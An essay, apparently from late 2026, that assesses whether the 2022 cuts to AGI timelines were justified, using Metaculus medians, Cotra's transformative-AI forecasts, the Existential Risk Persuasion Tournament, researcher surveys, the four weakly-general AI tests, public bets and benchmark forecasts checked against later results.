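# Were the 2022 cuts to AGI timelines justified? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

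## The forecasts that moved in 2022 and how a move can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. There is no standard test for it, so forecasters have to define it before predicting when it will arrive, and their predictions, called timelines, depend a good deal on the definition. During 2022, several of the best-known timelines moved earlier, some by more than a decade, after a few results from very large AI models. Enough has happened by December 2026 to ask whether those changes were justified.

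Most careful timelines are probability distributions, in which the forecaster divides 100% probability among the years ahead and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Someone with a median of 2040 may still see a 15% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives after 2050 or never, so a single year without AGI can't refute the forecast.

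Some forecasters avoid the term AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, prefers transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, which is growth of about 32% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts the threshold a little lower, at 20–30% a year for the whole world. The tenfold figure comes from the historical rise in the growth of world output, which by Cotra's numbers went from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850.

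Surveys of AI researchers use a third term, high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines it as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. The questionnaire includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do every job would count even if no firm ever bought one. Under Cotra's definition, the same machine would not count until economic growth had sped up.

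### What moved, and by how much

The results that set off the revisions came within about three months. At the end of March 2022 the AI company DeepMind published Chinchilla, a language model, and argued in the accompanying paper that developers had been training their models inefficiently, with too little data for the models' size. In April Google described PaLM, a language model much like OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 but far larger, and OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. At the end of June Google presented Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics and science.

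The most visible reaction was on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of questions and are scored for accuracy. In January 2020, Anthony (2020) had opened a question there titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires one system to pass four set tests. A harder question, about "general" AI, adds a robotic assembly task and a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person.

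The median forecast on the weakly general question fell so fast in April 2022 that accounts written days apart give different dates. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, gave 2036. Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that the median had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then fallen to 2033 within a week. Both were looking at the same question, since a reply to Leong's post describes it as being about one unified system solving four tasks, and the history recounted in other replies matches Alexander's. *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose writer kept checking the Metaculus page, has the median at November 2032 early in the afternoon of 19 April and at June 2032 less than three hours later.

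Confusing the two Metaculus questions is the more serious mistake. The harder one stood at mid-2036 at one point in July 2022, mid-2043 in September and 2040 by the end of October. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), an article by an outside writer published by the World Economic Forum, accordingly reports that in November 2022 Metaculus forecasters expected AGI by 2040. But Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records a median of 2028 for the weakly general question on 31 October, so either date could be accurately cited as a Metaculus forecast that autumn.

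| Day of the reading | Median on the weakly general question | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | Reply to Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Reply to Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
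| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |

The median came forward by about twenty years in the fourteen months after its October 2021 peak, but by less than five years when measured from August 2020. Much of the fall therefore reversed an earlier rise, and it is hard to find anyone who could explain that rise. In a later essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander writes that the forecast started at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after GPT-3. He complains that users over-reacted to GPT-3, added back about fifteen of the lost years "for approximately no reason", and then went lower than ever in response to papers that mostly confirmed what people already suspected. ChatGPT had little to do with the fall. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), written nine days later, judges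 that it had not moved the forecast much.

It is also unclear whether existing forecasters changed their minds in April or new ones with shorter timelines joined, as Basil Halperin pointed out in reply to Leong. Halperin counted 354 forecasters on the question, up from 284 a month earlier. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, and its rule of thumb is that on a question with *n* forecasters, about √*n* new predictions are enough to shift the community figure substantially. For 284 forecasters that is about 17, so 70 newcomers could have caused the drop on their own. Nobody in the discussion managed to separate the two effects, so the April drop is weaker evidence of a considered change of view than it appears on the chart.

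Cotra's revision is easier to interpret because it is one person's and she published several points of the distribution. In 2020 she finished a report that estimated when somebody could afford the computing power to train a transformative model. Its median was close to 2050 (2052 in Alexander's account), and her personal view was much the same. In 2022 she gave new personal numbers.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast |
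|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

For 2036, the year she had used as a benchmark in the report, her probability went from 15% to 35%. She expressed the strength of that change as a ratio of odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05

Cotra judged everything she had seen and thought through since 2020 to be about three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, her probability rose only from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her median moved ten years earlier, but that describes the rest of her distribution poorly, because most of the change was at the near end.

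Readers found the shape of Cotra's new forecast odd. It implies a bit over 3 percentage points of probability a year from 2030 to 2036, almost 4 a year until 2040, and then only 1 a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending on training runs was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep rising that fast for decades, so the chance per year should be high during the boom and fall after it. One reader answered that this justifies a decline, but not such a sharp one at 2040 unless she was confident about when the money would run out. Cotra had herself called the numbers volatile, and she attributed part of the shift to a lower bar for what counts as transformative, which is a change in what she was forecasting rather than new evidence about the world.

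### The forecasts that stayed long

In 2026 we can't tell whether a median AGI forecast of 2040 is right, only whether it looks better or worse than another forecast. One obvious comparison is with the same forecaster's earlier estimate. A more demanding one is with the forecasts of people who could read the same papers at the time and still expected AGI much later.

The best-documented group of that kind took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022, until 31 October. The 169 participants were 89 experts in various fields and 80 superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their arguments, and competed for prizes. One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions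 well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046 (2029 to 2097). The AI specialists among them also had a median of 2046, though only nine of them answered.

Hadshar points out that this bar is higher than that of the weakly general Metaculus question and lower than that of the harder one. Anybody who accepted both Metaculus medians on the closing day should therefore have expected the tournament's system between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters expected it twenty years after 2040, and even the experts expected it six years after, so differences in definition don't explain the gap.

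Both camps agreed that recent progress was impressive. Teams that argued for late dates thought that the gains from scale might run out, training data might run short, the last part of the problem might be the hardest, and a recession or a deliberate slowdown could delay progress. They also noted that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record and that Metaculus users tended to be optimistic about AI. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. Over the tournament, the spread of their median dates on this question shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. It is unclear how much weight the superforecasters deserve here, because their record comes from questions that settle within months or a few years, and there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates.

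AI researchers' combined forecast barely moved. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 replies, some partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022. PaLM and Gato were already public by then. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 37 years, which AI Impacts first reported as 2059 and Grace and colleagues later gave as 2060. The same question had produced 2061 in 2016, so the date had moved by only a year or two despite progress that included everything from GPT-2 to PaLM.

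That steadiness is not very reassuring, because the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which is nearly the same question. Their answer was 2164, more than a century later, and 28 years later than it had been in 2016. People who were asked for the probability by a given year also produced later dates than people who were asked for the year matching a given probability. Many of the researchers had probably never thought hard about the question, so 2060 is a useful record of what the field would say if asked, but it carries little weight against a worked-out forecast. The respondents who gave that median also put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2029, so they did not rule out an early arrival.

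### Direction, size and reasons

A forecaster can revise a timeline in the right direction but by the wrong amount, or get both right for reasons that turn out to be false. The direction, size and reasons therefore need separate tests.

A forecast moved in the right direction if later evidence fits the new forecast better than the old one. For the longer-range forecasts, whether the event has happened by 2026 is almost worthless as evidence. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a probability of about 90% that 2026 would end without transformative AI. Her 2020 forecast, which did not reach a 10% chance of transformative AI until about 2032, gave that outcome a probability between 90% and 100%. The ratio between the two is at least 0.9, so the absence of transformative AI would count only very slightly against the shortening. The weakly general question is more informative, since a median of October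 2027 means that the forecasters gave the event close to even odds of happening by now, but that date has not passed either. Nearly all the useful evidence on direction is indirect: what AI systems can do by 2026, how fast they got there, and which forecasters would have been surprised.

If one looks only at medians, moving a forecast to an earlier date reduces its error whenever the true date falls before the midpoint between the old and new dates. Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 was an improvement if transformative AI arrives before 2045, and the Metaculus move from 2047 to 2027 was an improvement if a system passes the four tests before 2037. An improvement can still be too small or too large. If transformative AI came in 2029, Cotra's move would have been in the right direction but eleven years too small. Alexander quotes a high-ranked Metaculus forecaster who thought in 2022 that the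 community had been far out of line with progress before the drop and perhaps still was after it. The midpoint rule is a rough guide because it ignores how widely a forecaster spread probability around the median.

The apparent size of the change also depends on the baseline. The Metaculus forecast fell by twenty years from its October 2021 level, which may well look like an over-reaction. But if the right date turns out to be around 2030, the forecasters of August 2020 were close, the drift into the 2040s during 2021 was the mistake, and most of the fall in 2022 corrected it.

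Some Metaculus users gave reasons for the drop at the time. One argued that PaLM showed Google could turn money into better models almost automatically, with no theoretical breakthrough needed. Another said the results were predictable but still removed doubt about whether the known trends would continue. Both claims are about what drives progress, so evidence from the years since can test them. Other explanations for the drop have nothing to do with evidence about AI. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, Alexander, who did not think the April results were bigger news than GPT-3, worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because those around them hold it. Many Metaculus AI forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a despairing and widely read post. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, offered a more charitable explanation: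 striking events prompt people to rethink their forecasts, and the rethinking, rather than the event itself, changes their minds. He had not updated his own forecast on the question for two years before returning to it that spring.

Two forecasters could cite the Chinchilla paper for opposite changes to their timelines, and an accurate date would not show which of them had understood it. The paper found that the data for a training run should grow in proportion to the size of the model, N. Cotra's 2020 report had assumed slower growth, in proportion to N^0.8. Her method set the size of a transformative model by comparison with the human brain and then calculated the cost of training it, so the new rule meant more data, a higher cost and, taken alone, a later date. Someone who started from a target level of performance would instead expect an earlier date, because the paper showed how to reach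 that level with less computing. Metaculus users seem to have read it the second way.

Sound reasoning does not guarantee a good date either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look at Cotra's 2020 report, finds that the report was right on most of the points its critics disputed, but that its date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

### Why capability and economic effect can give different verdicts

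All three tests need a measure of progress, and the 2022 forecasts use two kinds. The Metaculus questions, the tournament's question and the researcher survey all concern what a machine can do. Forecasts of transformative AI concern the later effects on the economy. These effects lag behind capabilities because firms have to reorganise, regulators may object, and some tasks stay manual while the rest speed up.

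A Forecasting Research Institute survey shows how wide forecasters think that gap is. Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change, and for the chance of a year in which world output grows by more than 15%.

| Group | AGI by 2070 | Growth above 15% in a year by 2070 |
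|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% |
| AI specialists | 20% | 15% |

The superforecasters' second figure is less than a third of their first, while the AI specialists' is three quarters of theirs. These are medians of separate answers, so the ratios give only a hint of what each group believed. They suggest that a typical AI specialist would expect the boom to follow AGI and a typical superforecaster would not, which would mean the groups disagreed about economics at least as much as about AI.

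The answers were not very coherent, which limits how much anyone should rely on them. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070, but the chance of something happening cannot fall when the deadline is later. They also gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, shortly after their median date for the tournament's "advanced AI" had come out at 2060. Those two answers are consistent only if they thought a system that passed all four of the tournament's tests would still be far short of AGI.

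Cotra's forecast combines the two yardsticks. Its definition is economic, but the 2020 model behind it estimates when somebody could afford to train a sufficiently capable system, and she told Filan that shortages of data or suitable training environments could delay the system's actual arrival beyond that date. Her model also left out outside events that might halt AI research. One reader of her 2022 update objected that regulation alone might add twenty years, in which case every forecast that ignored it would look foolish in hindsight. Respondents to the researcher survey were likewise told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

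Suppose that by 2030 AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, while world output grows at 4% a year because companies and governments are slow to hand the work over to it. The Metaculus forecasters who moved to the late 2020s would have been about right, and the superforecasters' 2060 would look far too late. It would be too early to judge Cotra's date for transformative AI, and nothing yet would count against a superforecaster who had given explosive growth a 3.8% chance.

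## Metaculus questions and public bets with fixed terms

A few forecasts and bets from 2022 have terms strict enough for later events to settle them. The most important is the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, because its median fell to October 2027 during 2022 and that date is now less than eleven months away.

The question appears to still be open in December 2026. A copy of the Metaculus listing from 26 October shows a live forecast, but its figures are the same as in a copy from 26 July. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of public predictions about AI, listed the question as pending on 4 September. How much the lack of a resolution counts against the 2022 forecasters depends on why no system has qualified.

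### The four tests

Our World in Data's copy of the question, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), gives the early wording. A typical college-educated person should find all four tests easy. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates a system that passes them, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can. If people disagree, Anthony, who wrote the question, and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities became public, even if the ruling comes later. A vote in 2027 could therefore set a date in 2026, and a qualifying system could already exist while the question is still open.

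One test is a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner contest was a yearly chatbot competition, and its silver medal was for a text-only program that judges could not tell from a person. Nobody ever won it. The best evidence that a machine now could comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real human. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is too close to half to distinguish it from the real people. They picked the two baselines, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and GPT-4o, 23% and 21% of the time.

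That is a strong result, but the Loebner standard is probably harder. Metaculus administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests asked the chatbots trick questions. Five minutes with a study participant is easier to pass than a long interrogation by someone who knows where chatbots fail. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, put the chance at 60% before it closed.

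The Winograd test measures whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The question requires 90% on a robust set of such sentences and gives Winogrande, a large and deliberately difficult collection, as an example. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a tally in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credits GPT-3 with passing. That looks too generous, because in OpenAI's 2020 results GPT-3 fell just short of 90% on the original Winograd sentences and scored below 80% on Winogrande. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023, and today's models are so much stronger that one would very probably clear 90%.

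Mollick's claim that GPT-4 met the requirement on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, is sounder. The 75th percentile was a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in March 2023. A technical objection remains, because the question requires the system to work from images of the exam pages, while OpenAI supplied images only for problems that contained them. The early wording also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be very hard to check for a model trained on much of the web, but a later wording omits that condition. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so school mathematics is unlikely to be delaying the question's resolution.

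The remaining requirement is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984 in which an explorer hunts for keys in an underground pyramid. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms of the first level within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) analyzes the map and reports that, to finish the level, a player has to collect three of the four keys, keep two of them unused until the third-to-last room, and pass through at least 15 rooms. A player can therefore finish without seeing the other nine rooms, so neither a high score nor a completed level proves that a program has met the criterion.

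Specialised programs now learn the game quickly. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, which uses a language model to propose sub-goals and to help build a model of how the game works. It learns the skills through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In each of three runs, AgentOWL mastered all 18 of its goals in *Montezuma's Revenge* within a million steps, while every rival method got stuck at 13. At the usual four frames a step, a million steps is about 19 hours of play, well inside the limit. But these were 18 goals, not 24 rooms, and AgentOWL only plays games, so it could not take the other tests.

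### One system for everything

Mollick's tally has a larger problem than GPT-3's score, which is that it names three different models for three tests, while the question requires "a single unified software system". The system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the Atari game. Anthony describes the purpose as ruling out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems". GPT-4.5 could presumably do most of what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, so the rule is not a great obstacle for the three written tests. It is less safe to assume that one system could combine them with the Atari game.

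The rule also allows a developer to train one network on exactly these four tests, and such a network might be useless for anything else. A company could have tried to settle the question this way.

One forecaster predicted 2034 when the community median was 2042. From the start, this person's main doubt was whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game-playing in one system. If researchers found the combination dull, the question might resolve long after the abilities existed. Then DeepMind presented Gato, which did both. The forecaster took this as proof that researchers cared about the combination, and moved the prediction to 2026.

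The original worry now looks better founded than the reassurance. Gato showed that the combination was possible, but the leading models of the following years were language models whose developers competed on conversation, code and office work. In a betting market titled *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one participant bet on No, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule, both of which were still obstacles a year later.

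### A gap in ability, or a test nobody has run?

The forecasters who chose 2026 were wrong about what AI could do if general-purpose models can't learn the game, but if the models could learn it and nobody has tried, they were mainly wrong about what researchers would bother to do.

The gap in ability looks real until the middle of 2026. *TextAtari* (2025) gave three open models written descriptions of Atari games, and they scored below a tenth of human performance in more than 90% of cases. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, describes a trial with stronger models, in which seven AI agents each had a computer and a week, at three hours a day, to complete as many games as possible. The agents could choose the games themselves, and they won none.

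ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest measurement. It is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. This is close to what the Atari test was meant to measure. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* discussed the results in spring 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. At that point, there was very little evidence that the Atari test was a formality.

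That changed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September 2026, reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Astra reached 99.9% with a different connection that preserved its reasoning between requests, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Much of the apparent weakness at games came from a lack of memory between moves.

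AI models later won longer games. A blogger named Kenny reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) that Astra won *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on 21 September after 37,140 turns. In January, other models had struggled with the game using harnesses that Kenny built by hand. Astra wrote its own harness and won on the third attempt. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model also finished a three-dimensional puzzle game, at a cost of $571.

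The Atari test differs from Astra's *NetHack* play. *NetHack* waits for the player and appears as text, and Kenny allowed Astra to consult outside material, including the game's source code, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* needs well-timed jumps and the question limits the system to what is on the screen. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour trial of *Minecraft* in which the model got further than any earlier AI, but an explosion set it back badly and it then spent hours growing vegetables. A hundred hours of Atari might go wrong in a similar way.

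Still, since September the more likely explanation is that nobody has run the test. Cost is not the obstacle, since 100 hours at the hourly rate of the *Portal* run would come to about $2,400. Forecasters seem to have expected the delay to come from the other requirements, or from the need to combine them, rather than from the game. In late 2025, a small group of 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected that by April 2026 an AI would learn the game in under half an hour. That was about eighteen months earlier than the median for the four tests together, though this is a rough comparison because the two questions have different terms.

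Astra also lacks a proper Turing test. When AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test. Two of the four tests therefore lack a suitable trial of the system most likely to pass them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI in September "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived, but these remarks can't resolve the question because, as AGI Society points out, neither man named a test or a threshold.

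### The general question

The harder Metaculus question leaves much less room for this kind of dispute. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists its main requirements: a two-hour adversarial Turing test that goes beyond text, high competence across many fields, and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. The car is a large scale model, not a real one. The same single-system rule applies.

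Current models could probably pass the written parts, which use question sets from 2020 and 2021. It is less clear that they could pass the Turing test, which requires two hours with a hostile judge, because conversations in the study by Jones and Bergen lasted only five minutes.

The robotics criterion is further from being met. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) described experiments in which language models controlled a range of bodies, including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported a more systematic test. Each model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This is a sensible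 way to measure learning, but Artificial Analysis calls it a research preview. Getting a physical robot to assemble the small parts of a model car from a booklet would be a considerable step beyond this simulation, so the unmet criterion probably does reflect a real gap in ability.

### Where the medians went after 2022

The median forecast for weakly general AI kept moving earlier for a while after 2022, then moved later again. In 2023, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, when the question had 747 forecasters. In March 2025, Metaculus still showed 2026, with 1,591 forecasters. The later readings also come from Metaculus, beginning with the June 2025 version of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

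| Time of the reading | Weakly general median | General median | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| March 2025 | 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
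| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The last reading is only eight weeks earlier than the one from December 2022, so after more than three and a half years of new models, the crowd's forecast had returned almost exactly to where the 2022 shortening left it. The July and October figures are identical, so this forecast may well date from before GPT-6 Astra. If it does, it doesn't reflect the strongest evidence that a general-purpose model can learn games.

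The 2023 forecast has done worse. Its median date, January 2026, passed without a qualifying system, as did 18 October 2025, an even earlier median that *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded when it opened. Missing a median date doesn't by itself make a forecast bad, but forecasters also moved their median about two years later in the 15 months between March 2025 and June 2026, which suggests they came to think they had cut their timelines too far. If forecasters over-reacted on this question, they did so mostly after 2022.

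Agreement between the 2022 median and the latest one is still weak evidence that either is right. Many of the same people may be making the same mistake twice, and some may be forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the four tests, a common complaint about both questions. Progress on the tests is better evidence, and it supports the 2022 cut. By the midpoint rule, the 2022 forecast improved on the October 2021 one if a system qualifies before 2037, and on the August 2020 one if a system qualifies before about the start of 2030. Two tests are nearly passed, another has been passed in a milder form, and the fourth looks feasible, so a system seems likely to qualify even by the earlier date.

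Forecasters have changed their minds more on the general question, which uses a harder definition of AGI. Their median was 2040 in October 2022. The latest median is over nine years earlier, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Judged by the latest forecast, the late-2022 median looks too late, even after a year of shortening.

The forecast for weakly general AI is volatile, so a single reading deserves little weight. Between June and late July 2026, the median moved more than nine months earlier. The latest forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before 23 September 2026. That date has passed, but the question could still resolve to an earlier date because rulings can be backdated.

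### Bets that people offered in 2022

Bets have an advantage over a community median because someone has to state the terms on which they would lose. In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that talk of AGI within three to seven years was overblown. On LessWrong, they offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one item on a list of milestones would happen by the start of 2026. The list included high scores on academic and programming benchmarks, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. Two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded during 2023, about two years before the deadline.

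This is good evidence that shortening timelines in 2022 was right, because two well-informed sceptics had themselves chosen the milestones as signs of rapid progress. It is weaker evidence about how much to shorten them, because much of the list consisted of exams and benchmarks, where language models improved fastest. The sceptics could lose on those terms even if AGI were decades away.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set a harder standard. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him $100,000 at even odds and named five tasks, of which an AI would have to manage three by then:

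- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- do the same with a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Musk never accepted the bet, and its deadline would still be three years away. One item already looks close to being met. According to AGI Society, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, after a stronger internal model had produced the argument. The cooking item does not look close, and neither does the car-building robot.

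Marcus later found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Their bet covers ten tasks and runs to the end of 2027, and Brundage wins if AI meets at least eight. In September 2026 Marcus called Astra impressive but knew of no AI that had met any of the ten, according to a forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus is a party to the bet, so his judgment isn't neutral. Still, two sets of fixed terms can differ widely. With Astra available, one set looks nearly complete, while none of the tasks in this bet has been met, at least on Marcus's reading.

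The most clearly settled forecast concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Early in 2022, before PaLM, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, each estimated the chance that by 2025 an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits. Yudkowsky put it above 16% and Christiano below 8%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2025 Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as a hit.

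Yudkowsky had thought the event at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one, on this evidence alone. That is a modest shift, and a gold medal in mathematics is far from AGI. Perhaps more important, the event happened even though both had given it low odds. Yudkowsky, who was arguing for faster progress, would commit only to "above 16%".

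The Olympiad forecast was also the only one to come true of the five that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026. The misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the boldest predictions, so its one-in-five hit rate is not a fair measure of forecasters in general.

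## Forecasts of benchmark scores and milestones, checked against results

Nobody will be able to grade an AGI forecast with a median of 2040 for many years, but forecasters also make shorter-term predictions, such as the best score on a particular test next June or the year in which an AI first proves a publishable theorem. These can be checked sooner, and there are enough of them to compare groups of forecasters. They show whether forecasters expected too little of AI before timelines shortened in 2022, and whether they expected too much afterwards.

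### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH, which his own group had built, consists of competition problems with free-form answers. MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two measured how well a program recognises actions in short videos and how well an image classifier handles pictures altered to fool it. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark by predicting the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years.

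The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI had made roughly four years of expected progress in one. On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, while resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

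The MATH record came from Minerva, which Google published on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the 2023 forecast would have failed instead.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability, which partly excuses their errors. Eli Lifland, a well-regarded forecaster who took part, thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had no registered forecasts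 from them, but he recalled being told that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The Hypermind forecasts come from August and September 2021, just before the Metaculus median for weakly general AI peaked at 2047. Different people made the two sets of predictions, but the MATH result suggests that expectations in general were too low that autumn. The Metaculus median had already fallen to January 2029 by 19 June 2022, less than two weeks before Minerva, so Minerva can't have caused most of the fall. Its result served as a test of the new, shorter forecasts, which held up better than the old ones.

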